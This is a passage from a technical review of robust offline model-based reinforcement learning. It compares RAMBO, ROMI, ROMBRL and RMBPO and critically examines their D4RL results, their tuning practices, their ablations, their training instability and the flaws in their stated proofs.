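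A second small task compares RAMBO with COMBO, a model-based method that adds pessimism by lowering the critic's values directly. The agent takes one action and receives a reward. The recorded actions form four narrow clusters with average rewards of 1.5, 1.25, 1 and 0.5, and every action far from a cluster gives 0.5. Over 20 runs, RAMBO averaged 1.49, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and COMBO averaged 1.41, with a standard deviation of 0.12. These figures are consistent with one RAMBO run and seven COMBO runs ending at the second-best cluster and all the others at the best.

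Rigter and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. COMBO lowers the values between clusters from the start, so a policy that improves in small steps can get stuck at a mediocre cluster. In RAMBO, the critic's values for unrecorded actions are too high at first, so the policy can cross the gaps before training the model lowers those values. However, RAMBO may need more iterations. This explanation is plausible for this task, but they do not test whether it accounts for the results on the robots.

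### Results in 2022

RAMBO had the highest total score of the methods that Rigter and colleagues compared on the 12 MuJoCo datasets in D4RL. Each row below gives the sum of the normalised scores for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. MOReL penalises imagined transitions where the model is uncertain, and CQL has no dynamics model.

| Dataset | RAMBO | MOReL | COMBO | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 73.1 | 116.5 | 63.7 | 28.7 |
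| medium | 257.3 | 215.3 | 224.6 | 199.4 |
| medium-replay | 250.5 | 183.6 | 184.2 | 232.3 |
| medium-expert | 245.3 | 257.6 | 297.2 | 307.0 |
| Total | 826.2 | 773.0 | 769.7 | 767.4 |

RAMBO's lead comes from the medium and medium-replay datasets. It did worse than the other three on the medium-expert data, mainly because of Walker2d, where it scored 68.3 and CQL scored 109.4. Rigter and colleagues consider this a minor concern because imitating the best 10% of trajectories works better than offline reinforcement learning on such data. That advice is useful if you know the dataset contains expert behaviour, but it does not explain why other offline methods did better than RAMBO on it.

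On the six AntMaze datasets, where the maximum total is 600, RAMBO scored 67.0. IQL, which has no dynamics model, scored 378.0, and plain imitation of the data scored 120.0. MOReL scored 0 on all six. In a later thesis, Rigter calls the cause unclear. One proposed explanation is that model-based policies leave the region covered by the data and hit the walls. An adversarial model ought to prevent this, but Rigter suggests that it may fail because AntMaze has more than 50 state and action dimensions, against about 20 in the other tasks. The model then has to become pessimistic about far more state-action combinations that are missing from the data, and training may be too slow to reach them. Rigter proposes checking whether the learned policies actually leave the region covered by the data.

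### Tuning

For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues ran three settings (k = 2 with λ = 0.0003, k = 5 with λ = 0.0003, and k = 5 with λ = 0) and reported whichever scored best in the real simulator. With five runs per setting and 100 test episodes per run, this took 1,500 episodes per dataset. For the MuJoCo robots, that is up to 1.5 million steps in that simulator, which is more than the million transitions in the medium dataset for Hopper and more testing than most hospitals or factories could do.

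The practice is common. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, classify it as policy selection before deployment and warn that scores obtained this way partly reflect how much tuning each method received. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) uses one setting for each group of tasks, on the grounds that choosing the best one for each dataset can be too optimistic. Tuning can also reverse a ranking. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), IQL outperformed another method, BCQ, only after tuning.

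RAMBO's lead depends on the choice of settings. With k = 5 and λ = 0.0003 on every MuJoCo dataset, its total score is 740.1, below MOReL, COMBO and CQL. The scores for those methods come from other papers, which did their own tuning, so this comparison is not like for like either. With k = 2, the critic's values diverged on two of the 12 datasets.

The third setting has no adversary, and it performed best on four MuJoCo datasets: the random data for HalfCheetah and all the Walker2d data except medium-expert. On AntMaze, 42.0 of RAMBO's 67.0 points came from this setting. Those scores are evidence for model-based training with short rollouts, not for adversarial dynamics.

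Rigter and colleagues also tried choosing among the three settings without the simulator. For each dataset, they picked the setting with the lowest sum of the critic's average value at the end of training and the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations. They then reran the chosen setting with five new random seeds. The MuJoCo total was 785.5, still slightly above MOReL's 773.0, and the AntMaze total was 37.8. This procedure was not entirely offline, because the shortlist of three came from experience with the same benchmarks.

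The new runs also help to test whether luck inflated the original scores. If three settings are equally good and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10, the best of three five-run averages is about 3.8 points too high, which would add about 45 points over 12 datasets. But on the six datasets where both procedures chose the same setting, the new runs totalled 519.0 and the original ones 512.9, so luck seems to have contributed little there. The entire loss from offline selection came from the other six, where the rule chose a different setting.

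### What the ablation can show

To measure the effect of adversarial training, Rigter and colleagues removed it and kept the rollout length chosen for each dataset. The MuJoCo total fell from 826.2 to 694.4, which they present as evidence that adversarial training is crucial. But the comparison favours RAMBO, because its total already used the best-scoring λ for each dataset. On four datasets that was λ = 0, which means no adversary, so removing the adversary could not change the score. The whole drop of 131.8 comes from the other eight datasets, where a setting with an adversary had scored best.

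The scores for the individual settings allow a fairer comparison, with k = 5 throughout and only λ changing. The last column is an approximate standard error for the change, calculated from the reported variation between runs:

| Robot, four datasets each | λ = 0 | λ = 0.0003 | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 176.9 | 290.9 | +114.0 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 273.1 | 278.4 | +5.3 | 8 |
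| Walker2d | 234.2 | 170.8 | −63.4 | 38 |
| Total | 684.2 | 740.1 | +55.9 | 44 |

Adversarial training clearly improved scores on Hopper. Most of the gain came from two datasets, medium (from 47.5 to 92.8) and medium-replay (from 36.7 to 93.5). The new runs for offline selection again scored above 90 on both, though with k = 2 on medium-replay. Adversarial training made almost no difference on HalfCheetah and may have lowered scores on Walker2d. The overall gain is not much larger than its standard error. On AntMaze, the score was lower with the adversary (35.0) than without it (45.8).

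The ablation also cannot show why performance on Hopper improved. The model may have become pessimistic about unrecorded actions, as intended, but the adversarial updates also keep changing the model during training, which could by itself stop the policy from exploiting one fixed set of errors. A control that changed the model by the same amount in random directions would separate these explanations, but the paper does not include one. Testing a wider range of λ would also help, since stronger pessimism should visibly affect the critic's values. Rigter and colleagues report only that λ has no effect when it is too small and makes training unstable when it is too large. When Qiao and colleagues later raised it to 0.1, training collapsed.

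## Why adversarial model training becomes unstable, and two repairs

RAMBO's adversary has little effect at low settings and ruins training at higher ones. Qiao and colleagues trained RAMBO on nine D4RL datasets with five values of λ, the weight on lowering the policy's value. The three smallest values gave almost the same value estimates and scores. At the two largest, the critic's estimates diverged and performance collapsed. On the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, the estimates fell to very negative numbers. The middle columns below apply the simplified formula from the previous section, in which the adversary shifts a prediction by λp/d standard deviations:

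| λ | Shift if the policy takes an action as often as the data | Shift if it takes the action 1,000 times as often | Datasets with an exploding gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.3 | none |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 5 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50 | 2 of 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 7 of 9 |

A useful setting may exist between 0.005 and 0.05, a range the sweep skipped.

The sweep also conflicts with RAMBO's best result. Rigter and colleagues found a large gain on Hopper's medium-replay data when they raised λ from 0 to 0.0003. Qiao and colleagues included that dataset among their nine but report almost no effect from the same change. They used a later reimplementation of RAMBO, so the benefit on Hopper may depend on details of the code. That would weaken the main evidence that RAMBO's adversary helps.

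### How the values run away

Qiao and colleagues attribute the instability first to the fixed multiplier, λ. In the constrained problem, λ should change during training so that the adversary's influence weakens when the model strays too far from the data. RAMBO keeps λ fixed, so the adversary's influence stays the same however far the model has moved.

Nothing directly limits the model's predictions away from the data, so the worst-case value of an unrecorded action can be arbitrarily low. The policy should learn to avoid such actions, but during training it still tries them in imagined rollouts. The critic learns their low values and, because it is a neural network, also lowers its estimates for similar recorded actions.

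The critic and the model can amplify each other's errors. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 per step, so its true value is 100 at γ = 0.99, but the model always predicts a next state worth δ less than the correct one. The critic's estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99(V − δ), which gives V = 100 − 99δ. If δ is 2, the critic estimates a value of −98 instead of 100.

In that example the estimate is far too low, but it does settle. It may not settle if δ grows as the estimate falls. This can happen because the model relies on the critic to find bad states. As the critic's errors grow, the differences between neighbouring states can grow too, and the same small change in a prediction then costs more. Let D be the underestimate, 100 − V, and let the shortfall be δ₀ + aD. Each round of updates replaces D with

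$$0.99\,(1+a)\,D + 0.99\,\delta_0$$

This grows without limit once *a* exceeds about 0.01. Real transitions make up half of RAMBO's training batches and dampen the loop, but they dampen it least for actions that weren't recorded.

Large values alone should not make the gradient explode, because RAMBO rescales the values in each batch. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the adversary seeks out regions where value drops sharply. Another possibility is that the predicted standard deviation σ shrinks, since the gradient of a Gaussian's log-probability with respect to its mean is of order 1/σ. Their paper does not report σ, so the cause remains uncertain.

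### ROMI: a target for each prediction

Qiao and colleagues' own method, ROMI, replaces the open-ended push towards low values with a specific target. For each recorded transition (s, a, s′), it does the following:

1. Draw ten random states near the observed next state s′, with the distance ξ setting how far they may lie from it.
2. Find the lowest value that the critic gives to any of them. A slowly updated copy of the critic supplies these values, which keeps the target steady.
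3. Compare this target with the average value of the next states that the model predicts.

The value loss is the squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s \sim T_\psi(\cdot|s,a)} V(\hat s) - \min_i V(\tilde s_i)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here ψ are the model's weights and s̃ᵢ are the ten sampled states. Suppose the sampled states have values between 288 and 305, and the model's predictions have an average value of 299. The target is then 288 and the loss is 121. If the average later falls to 280, the same loss pushes it back up, whereas RAMBO's adversarial term would keep lowering it.

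The loss uses only recorded transitions. For other actions, ROMI relies on the network to generalise this mild pessimism.

### Keeping the predictions accurate

A model trained only on this loss could predict the wrong state as long as that state had the right value. A crouching Hopper and a leaning one may both have a value of 288, but they move differently at the next step, and the errors compound over a rollout.

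ROMI therefore trains the model by maximum likelihood and uses the value loss only to decide how much each transition counts. A small weighting network gives every recorded transition a weight between 0.5 and 2. The model takes one step on the weighted likelihood loss, and ROMI then differentiates through that step to see how each weight affected the value loss. With ℓᵢ for the negative log-likelihood of transition i, wᵢ for its weight and β for the step size, the calculation is

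$$\psi' = \psi - \beta\sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i(\psi), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}(\psi')}{\partial w_i} = -\beta\;\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}(\psi')\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\psi)$$

If the two gradients on the right point in similar directions, fitting transition i also brings the predicted values closer to their pessimistic targets, so the weighting network learns to raise that transition's weight. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the network learns to lower it.

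The range of weights limits how pessimistic the model can become. If 90% of recorded outcomes after some action are clean landings and 10% are stumbles, weights of 0.5 for landings and 2 for stumbles raise the predicted probability of a stumble from 10% to 31%, the maximum. In a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo, each state and action has only one outcome, so reweighting matters only where the network cannot fit every transition exactly, or in how the network generalises. The narrow range of weights probably explains much of ROMI's stability across values of ξ.

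On the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah and Hopper, Qiao and colleagues trained directly on the value loss, without the weighting network. Predictions became less accurate and scores fell. They did not test the opposite change, giving every transition the same weight, which would have shown how much the pessimistic targets contribute.

### An error in the derivation

Qiao and colleagues derive the target from a Wasserstein uncertainty set, which limits how far the adversary can move probability on average. Their Proposition 4.1 states that

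$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{M}_\xi} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\,V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T}\Big[\min_{d(\hat s,\, s') \le \xi} V(\hat s)\Big]$$

where T̂ is the nominal model. This is false for the set they define. The left side limits the average distance moved, while the right side limits the distance for every sample.

Two outcomes are enough to show the difference. Suppose the nominal model predicts that Hopper's torso will lean by either 0° or 10°, with equal probability. Hopper falls at 12°, a fallen Hopper is worth 0, and any smaller lean is worth 10. With ξ = 1°, the results are:

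| Limit | The 0° outcome becomes | The 10° outcome becomes | Average distance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° for every sample | at most 1° | at most 11° | at most 1° | 10 |
| 1° on average | 0° | 12° | 1° | 5 |

Under the average limit, the adversary leaves the first outcome unchanged and uses all of its allowed movement to make Hopper fall in the second. The minimum under the per-sample limit is never lower than the minimum under the average limit, because moving every sample by at most ξ also keeps the average move within ξ. The two minimums are equal if, for example, value falls at a constant rate in some direction.

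The mistake is in the last step of the proof. A single Lagrange multiplier shared by all samples enforces an average limit, but the proof treats the result as a separate limit on each sample. The definition also averages over all recorded transitions, which would let the adversary save its budget for the most dangerous states, and the proof does not account for this.

ROMI is therefore less pessimistic than its stated uncertainty set requires. Defining the set by the largest displacement of any sample would make the proposition correct. This set may also be better, because a limit on average displacement lets the adversary concentrate large displacements on a few vulnerable samples. But Uehara and Sun's guarantee assumes an average limit, so it does not automatically apply to the corrected set.

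Random sampling also makes the target approximate. Hopper's state has 11 dimensions, so if value falls steadily in one direction, the lowest-valued of ten random points at distance ξ captures a little under half of the largest possible fall. This seems to matter little in practice, since using 20 or 30 points instead of ten changed the average score on six datasets by less than one point.

### The bound on the value estimate

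For every imagined state and action, Qiao and colleagues bound the critic's estimate Q̂ around the true value Q:

$$Q - \frac{\gamma(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \hat Q \;\le\; Q + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_1}{1-\gamma}$$

Here ε₁ is the largest gap between the value of the model's predictions and the pessimistic target, and ε₂ is the largest gap between the expected value of the real next state and that target. At γ = 0.99, the fraction γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so with ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 2 the estimate can be at most 247.5 too low or 49.5 too high. The estimate cannot fall without limit as long as both gaps stay finite.

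The upper limit offers less protection against model error than it appears to, because its proof defines the "true" value using the nominal model's transitions. If the nominal model wrongly predicts that Hopper never falls, Q̂ can contain the same error and stay within the limit. To limit overestimation in the real environment, ξ must be large enough that the pessimistic target is no higher than the expected value of the real next state.

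Another result bounds ε₁ by L(ε + ξ), where L is the maximum rate at which value changes with distance and ε is the model's prediction error during rollouts. This assumes that ε is bounded, but errors away from the data are the original problem. The bound also grows with ξ, so more pessimism loosens the guarantee against overestimation.

Qiao and colleagues also claim that training converges at a rate of 1/√K over K steps. The theorem requires learning rates of at least c₂/√K and at most c₁/K, for constants c₁ and c₂. No learning rate meets both conditions once K exceeds (c₁/c₂)², so the theorem does not apply to training runs longer than that.

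### ROMI's results

ROMI had the highest total on both of the main benchmarks. MOBILE and Count-MORL are model-based methods that use estimates of the model's uncertainty.

| Method | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 709.1 | 466.3 |
| RAMBO | 804.1 | 382.8 |
| MOBILE | 857.7 | 456.4 |
| Count-MORL | 927.5 | not tested |
| ROMI | 953.5 | 472.2 |

ROMI matched or beat RAMBO on every dataset in the table, and the difference is probably too large to be due to luck. However, Qiao and colleagues gave ROMI the true reward function, whereas RAMBO as published learns to predict rewards. ROMI's lead over Count-MORL is less certain, because they used the scores themselves to choose among four values of ξ and two rollout lengths for each dataset. ROMI's scores vary between runs by about 2.6 points on average. If all eight settings were equally good, picking the best five-run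 average for each dataset would add about 20 points to ROMI's total over 12 datasets, which is most of its 26-point lead.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from pessimism. Walker2d accounts for 75.7 of the 149.4 points by which ROMI beat RAMBO on D4RL. On all four Walker2d datasets, the chosen ξ was 0.01, the smallest and least pessimistic option.

ROMI's six AntMaze scores add up to 190.9 out of 600 (the paper's printed total is 186.5), compared with 94.6 for RAMBO and 173.4 for MOBILE. ROMI scored 0 and 6.4 in the two large mazes. Qiao and colleagues compared it only with other model-based methods on AntMaze, and all of them scored far below IQL's total in Rigter and colleagues' comparison.

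The best evidence that ROMI gives better control comes from tests that set ξ to 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Gradients stayed small, and on HalfCheetah a larger ξ clearly gave lower value estimates, as intended. But the tests did not include Hopper, the robot on which RAMBO's gradient exploded at the lower λ of 0.05. ROMI takes about 26% longer per epoch than RAMBO, mainly because of the weighting network, and uses almost the same memory.

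### Leaders and followers

Another repair changes how the policy and the model learn together. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, moves first and can choose its move by anticipating how the other player, the follower, will respond.

*A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) applied this idea to ordinary online learning. Its model minimises prediction error on the current policy's data, so it is not adversarial. The paper compared four training schemes on simulated robot tasks. When the policy and the model each took one small gradient step at a time, learning was slow. When each fully optimised against the other's previous version, learning was unstable, because a large change in the policy took it to states where the model was inaccurate. In the other two schemes, the leader adapted slowly and the follower quickly,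 and training was fast and steady whether the policy or the model led.

In robust learning, the policy is the natural leader because engineers choose it first and then deploy it in an uncertain environment, as Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*. With neural networks, the result can depend on which player moves first. The paper's adversary changes the environment directly, without a learned dynamics model. To discourage it from creating impossible tasks, the method rewards it for environments that a second agent can still solve.

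If φ\*(θ) is the model's best response to a policy with weights θ, the leader's full gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \nabla_\theta J + \Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the model as fixed. The second, the response term, accounts for how the model will change. Rajeswaran and colleagues dropped it to save computation, while Huang and colleagues kept it.

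A small example shows the effect of the response term. Suppose the policy and the model have one setting each, the policy's speed θ and the model's damage φ. The return is J = θ − θφ, and the model minimises J + 50φ², where the second term penalises departures from the nominal model. The model's best response is φ = θ/100, so the return after the response is θ − θ²/100, which reaches its maximum of 25 at θ = 50.

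Alternating updates treat φ as fixed and raise the speed θ as long as 1 − φ is positive. They settle at φ = 1 and θ = 100, where the return is 0. Adding the response term, −θ/100, makes the full gradient 1 − φ − θ/100, and training then settles at θ = 50.

### Adapting the model to the policy

Chen and colleagues brought this approach to offline learning with an adversarial dynamics model. Their method, ROMBRL, looks for the worst model whose average KL divergence from the nominal model P̄ on the data is at most ε. It adjusts the multiplier λ during training, using the objective

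$$\mathcal{L} = J(\theta,\phi) + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[D(\bar P\,\|\,P_\phi)\big] - \epsilon\Big)$$

Here λ multiplies the constraint, so a larger λ restrains the model more, the opposite of its role in RAMBO. Each iteration makes three updates, with separate learning rates η:

$$\begin{aligned}
\theta &\leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta J - (\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal L)^\top H\,\nabla_\phi J\big]\\
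\phi &\leftarrow \phi - \eta_\phi \nabla_\phi \mathcal L\\
\lambda &\leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[D(\bar P\,\|\,P_\phi)] - \epsilon)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The matrix H, built from second derivatives, describes how the worst model and its multiplier respond to a change in the policy. The last line updates the multiplier λ, which RAMBO keeps fixed. λ rises when the model is farther from the nominal one than allowed and falls when it is closer.

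This KL divergence puts the nominal distribution first, the reverse of the earlier KL examples, so the adversary can add outcomes that the nominal model rules out. If the nominal model gives a fall zero probability, a KL limit of 0.1 lets the adversary raise that probability to 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of update on the Walker2d medium data. Alternating updates with a fixed λ gave the lowest return. Adding a response term while keeping λ fixed raised the return only slightly, but the full method raised it a great deal. They conclude that the policy has to anticipate changes at the boundary of the uncertainty set.

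Chen and colleagues' own formula casts doubt on that explanation. Once the model has reached the exact worst case, the response term in the full method is zero. The worst model gives the lowest return of all permitted models, so a small move to another permitted model does not change the return to first order. In the speed example, a hard limit of φ ≤ 0.5 would make 0.5 the worst damage at every positive speed, so the model would not respond to a small change in speed. The response term can still matter while the model lags behind the policy. But the full method also differs from the other two in adjusting λ, which may explain most of the gain. The comparison does not include a run with an adjustable λ and no response term, which would settle this.

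The difference in learning speed matters. On Hopper's medium-replay data, ROMBRL performed well with a learning rate of 0.01 for the model and 0.0001 for the policy, but its score fell to about 3.3 when both rates were 0.01. ARMOR also makes its policy learn much more slowly than its adversary.

### Making the gradient affordable

The response term requires the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which has ten billion entries for a model with 100,000 weights, so ROMBRL uses two shortcuts.

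The first replaces the second derivatives of log-probabilities with products of first derivatives, using the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\phi}\big[\nabla^2_\phi \ln P_\phi(x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi \ln P_\phi(x)\,\nabla_\phi \ln P_\phi(x)^\top\big]$$

The matrix then becomes a sum of simple products, one for each sampled trajectory or transition. ROMBRL adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, cI, to make the sum invertible.

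The second shortcut, the Woodbury identity, inverts such a sum without ever forming the full matrix. With a single sample z, the inverse applied to a vector v is

$$(cI + zz^\top)^{-1}v = \frac{1}{c}\Big(v - z\,\frac{z^\top v}{c + z^\top z}\Big)$$

which needs only two dot products. With M sampled transitions, the largest matrix to invert directly is of order M × M, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of weights instead of at least its square. As a result, ROMBRL takes only about 13% longer per epoch than RAMBO.

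The first shortcut is exact only if rewards do not affect the average and the adversarial model matches the nominal one. Chen and colleagues say the error from rewards can be negligible when rewards are sparse, but Hopper gives a reward at nearly every step. Their main experiments also set ε to 10, which lets the two models differ widely. With that limit, a Gaussian model of Hopper, which predicts 11 state variables and the reward, could shift all 12 predictions by 1.3 standard deviations on every recorded transition. The convergence theorem they cite does not cover the practical algorithm because it requires unbiased gradients and a starting point near a solution. At ε = 10 and γ = 0.99, their bound on the policy's loss is at least 63,000 when the coverage coefficient is 1, although returns cannot exceed 100.

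ROMBRL also deals with the outdated rollouts that affect RAMBO's critic. It trains its own critic on new outcomes drawn from the current model. Its policy and model learn from recent rollouts, ignoring samples whose probability has already changed too much in the direction of the update.

### Results with and without noise

Most of Chen and colleagues' tests concern environment change. After training on the ordinary D4RL datasets, they added random noise to each state change in the simulator, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of that change. The clean scores, by contrast, measure protection against model error. EDAC and RORL, like CQL, have no dynamics model. The averages cover nine datasets, all those except the random ones:

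| Method | Clean simulator | With 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL did much better than RAMBO in both conditions, but slightly worse than MOBILE without noise. The drops under noise are hard to interpret, because the clean scores for the other methods come from a public code repository, while Chen and colleagues produced the noisy ones. With the same noise, RAMBO scored only 13.7 on Walker2d's medium data but 80.9 on its medium-replay data, which suggests failed training runs more than a general sensitivity to noise. The noise may also be too mild to be a strong test. Doubling it to 10% did not lower ROMBRL's score by even a tenth of a point on any of the four Hopper datasets.

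Larger disturbances seem to require a larger uncertainty set. On Hopper's medium-replay data with 20% noise, ε = 1 was too small, and raising it to 20 or 50 restored performance. One could not have learned this from clean simulator data, because the right ε depends on the noise at deployment.

Chen and colleagues also tested ROMBRL on control of a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion. Their simulator, which has random transitions, is a set of neural networks trained on records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In each of three tasks, the policy learned from 111,305 transitions to make a different plasma quantity follow a target. ROMBRL had the lowest average tracking error, 47.1, compared with 68.3 for CQL, 155.5 for MOBILE and 167.6 for RAMBO. It came first on two tasks and second to EDAC on the other.

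On the tokamak, every method used its settings for Walker2d's medium-expert data without further tuning. RAMBO performs poorly on that data, so the comparison probably understates what a tuned RAMBO could do. The number of runs is uncertain because the results tables give three random seeds and the appendix gives five.

Nobody has compared ROMI and ROMBRL directly. On the nine clean datasets, ROMI's published scores average 95.7 and ROMBRL's average 92.8. But Qiao and colleagues tuned ROMI's ξ for each dataset in the simulator, while Chen and colleagues used the same ε for ROMBRL on all nine, which is closer to what a designer could do without access to the real environment.

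## A separate pessimistic model beside the accurate one

RAMBO's adversarial updates overwrite the accurate model, so any damage to its predictions affects every later rollout. Herremans and colleagues avoid this with robust model-based policy optimisation (RMBPO), which puts the pessimism in a second network. They aim to protect against changes in the environment, not model error.

### Two networks

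RMBPO keeps the cycle of MBPO and makes two changes. It trains an auxiliary model next to the nominal one, and the policy practises in the auxiliary model. One round works like this:

1. Collect transitions and fit the nominal ensemble as in MBPO.
2. Start a rollout from a recorded state. The nominal model predicts a mean and a variance for every number in the next state and for the reward.
3. Standardise these means and variances and pass them to the auxiliary network, which outputs a second, pessimistic Gaussian. Draw the next state and reward from this Gaussian and continue the rollout.
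4. Update the policy and critic on the imagined transitions, again as in MBPO.
5. Update the auxiliary network so that its predictions have a lower value while staying close to the nominal ones.

The adversarial gradient in step 5 changes only the auxiliary network's weights. The nominal model learns only from recorded transitions, so its accuracy does not depend on how strong the adversary is. In RAMBO, the likelihood term and the value term act on the same weights, so a strong adversary can worsen predictions even for recorded transitions. A badly trained auxiliary network can still ruin RMBPO's policy, but the nominal model stays accurate and still serves as the reference point. Keeping the models separate matters more in online learning, where the nominal model has to keep improving as new data arrive. ROMBRL also measures how far its adversary departs from a separate nominal model, but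 its dataset never changes, so it can fit that model just once.

Having two networks also lets RMBPO constrain its adversary on actions that are missing from the data. It compares the two networks' predicted Gaussians, which it can do for any imagined state and action, so predictions for unfamiliar actions don't keep getting worse as they can in RAMBO. RAMBO's likelihood term needs a recorded outcome, so it cannot directly correct those predictions.

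The same restraint leaves RMBPO vulnerable to errors in the nominal model. Suppose the data contain no steep forward leans, and the nominal model confidently predicts that a steeply leaning Hopper stays upright. RMBPO then keeps the auxiliary model close to that wrong prediction, which only new data from the real environment can correct.

That remedy works less well when the policy is cautious. The policy trained in the pessimistic model also collects the real data, so if it avoids fast hopping, the nominal model learns little about fast hopping. Separating the models keeps pessimistic training from changing the nominal model's weights directly, but pessimism still affects the data that model learns from. Herremans and colleagues suggest that future work add a second, non-robust policy so that pessimism does not hinder exploration.

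### The loss and a one-dimensional case

Write p for the nominal Gaussian and g for the auxiliary one, with weights ψ. The auxiliary network minimises

$$J_g(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D(g_\psi\,\|\,p) + \eta\,\ln g_\psi(s',r\,|\,s,a,p)\,\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)\Big]$$

D is the KL divergence, V is the value of the next state in the pessimistic model, and η sets the strength of the adversary. (In the MBPO bound earlier, η stood for the return.) The last part is RAMBO's model gradient written as a loss, and minimising it makes high-value outcomes less likely. As in RAMBO, Herremans and colleagues subtract a baseline to reduce noise in the gradient.

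If v = r + γV(s′) is held fixed and outcomes come from g, the gradient is on average the same as that of a simpler objective:

$$D(g\,\|\,p) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_g[v]$$

The simplest example has one predicted number x, a standard normal nominal model, and an auxiliary model with mean μ and variance s². The divergence is then

$$D = \tfrac12\big(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\big)$$

Suppose first that v(x) = x, so a larger outcome is always better for the agent and the expected value is μ. Setting the derivatives of D + ημ to zero gives μ = −η and s² = 1. The auxiliary model keeps the nominal model's width and shifts its mean down by η standard deviations. This lowers the expected value by η and gives a KL divergence of η²/2.

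If v(x) = x², the worst outcome is x = 0, which the nominal model already predicts on average. The expected value is μ² + s², so the mean stays at 0 and the variance shrinks:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{1+2\eta}$$

With η = 0.5, the variance and the expected value both fall from 1 to 0.5. The pessimistic prediction is more certain than the nominal one here because any deviation from zero would help the agent. In a toy experiment, Herremans and colleagues fitted Gaussians with this loss for v = x, −x and x². The distributions moved towards low values, and the effect was stronger for larger η.

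Both solutions are also the exact worst cases among all distributions, not only Gaussians. The objective has the same form as the KL problem solved earlier, with η in place of β, so the distribution that minimizes it is proportional to p(x)e^(−ηv(x)). When v is linear or quadratic, this distribution is still Gaussian.

The loss can fail if value peaks at the predicted outcome and drops on both sides, as it might for a Hopper balanced upright. For v(x) = −x², the best variance is 1/(1 − 2η), which grows without limit as η approaches 0.5. At 0.5 and above there is no minimum, because widening the prediction always lowers the value by more than it adds to the divergence. More generally, an outcome one standard deviation from the mean must lower the value by less than 1/(2η). Herremans and colleagues used η = 0.004 on Hopper, which gives a comfortable threshold of 125. On InvertedPendulum, where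 a cart balances a pole, they used 0.3, which gives a threshold of only about 1.7. Real value functions level off, for example once the pole has fallen, so the variance would stay finite but could become very large.

### Why a fixed weight does not fix the size of the set

A hard KL limit of ε would let the adversary shift a Gaussian's mean by √(2ε) standard deviations, however much is at stake. Under RMBPO's loss, the shift depends on how much v varies among the outcomes that the nominal model considers likely. If v is linear in those outcomes and has a standard deviation of τ, the prediction moves by ητ standard deviations, the KL divergence is η²τ²/2, and the expected value falls by ητ². Hopper's η of 0.004 gives:

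| Standard deviation of v, τ | KL divergence | Loss of value per step | Total loss at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000008 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.0032 | 1.6 | 160 |

The last column assumes that every state on the policy's path has the same τ. The KL divergence grows by a factor of 400 from the first row to the last, although η does not change.

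Doubling every reward doubles τ and therefore quadruples the divergence. The divergence can also grow within a single training run. Early on, the critic's estimates are small and differ little between states, so the adversary is weak. As the policy improves, the estimates grow and differ more, which makes the adversary stronger, and the final size of the uncertainty set is not known in advance.

Herremans and colleagues set η to 0.3 on InvertedPendulum, 0.004 on Hopper and 0.001 on Walker2d, a 300-fold range. They suspect that the best value depends on the size of the state space. The formulas suggest that the spread in value matters too. A self-adjusting multiplier like ROMBRL's could hold the divergence near a chosen limit, which might remove some of this tuning.

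The loss of ητ² per step also means that RMBPO acts much like a variance penalty. When η is small, RMBPO lowers the value of each imagined step by η times the variance of v under the nominal model. If the nominal model predicts a single outcome with near certainty, this variance is close to zero, so RMBPO adds almost no pessimism.

This is awkward in MuJoCo, which is deterministic. Herremans and colleagues add random noise to the agent's actions inside the simulator, with a variance of 0.005 on Hopper and Walker2d and 0.2 on InvertedPendulum. The agent does not observe the noise, so the same state and chosen action can lead to different next states. The nominal model's predicted variance also reflects its own fitting errors, which lets the adversary move somewhat further from the nominal model where the fit is poor. Even so, RMBPO's benefit may depend partly on how noisy the training environment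 is.

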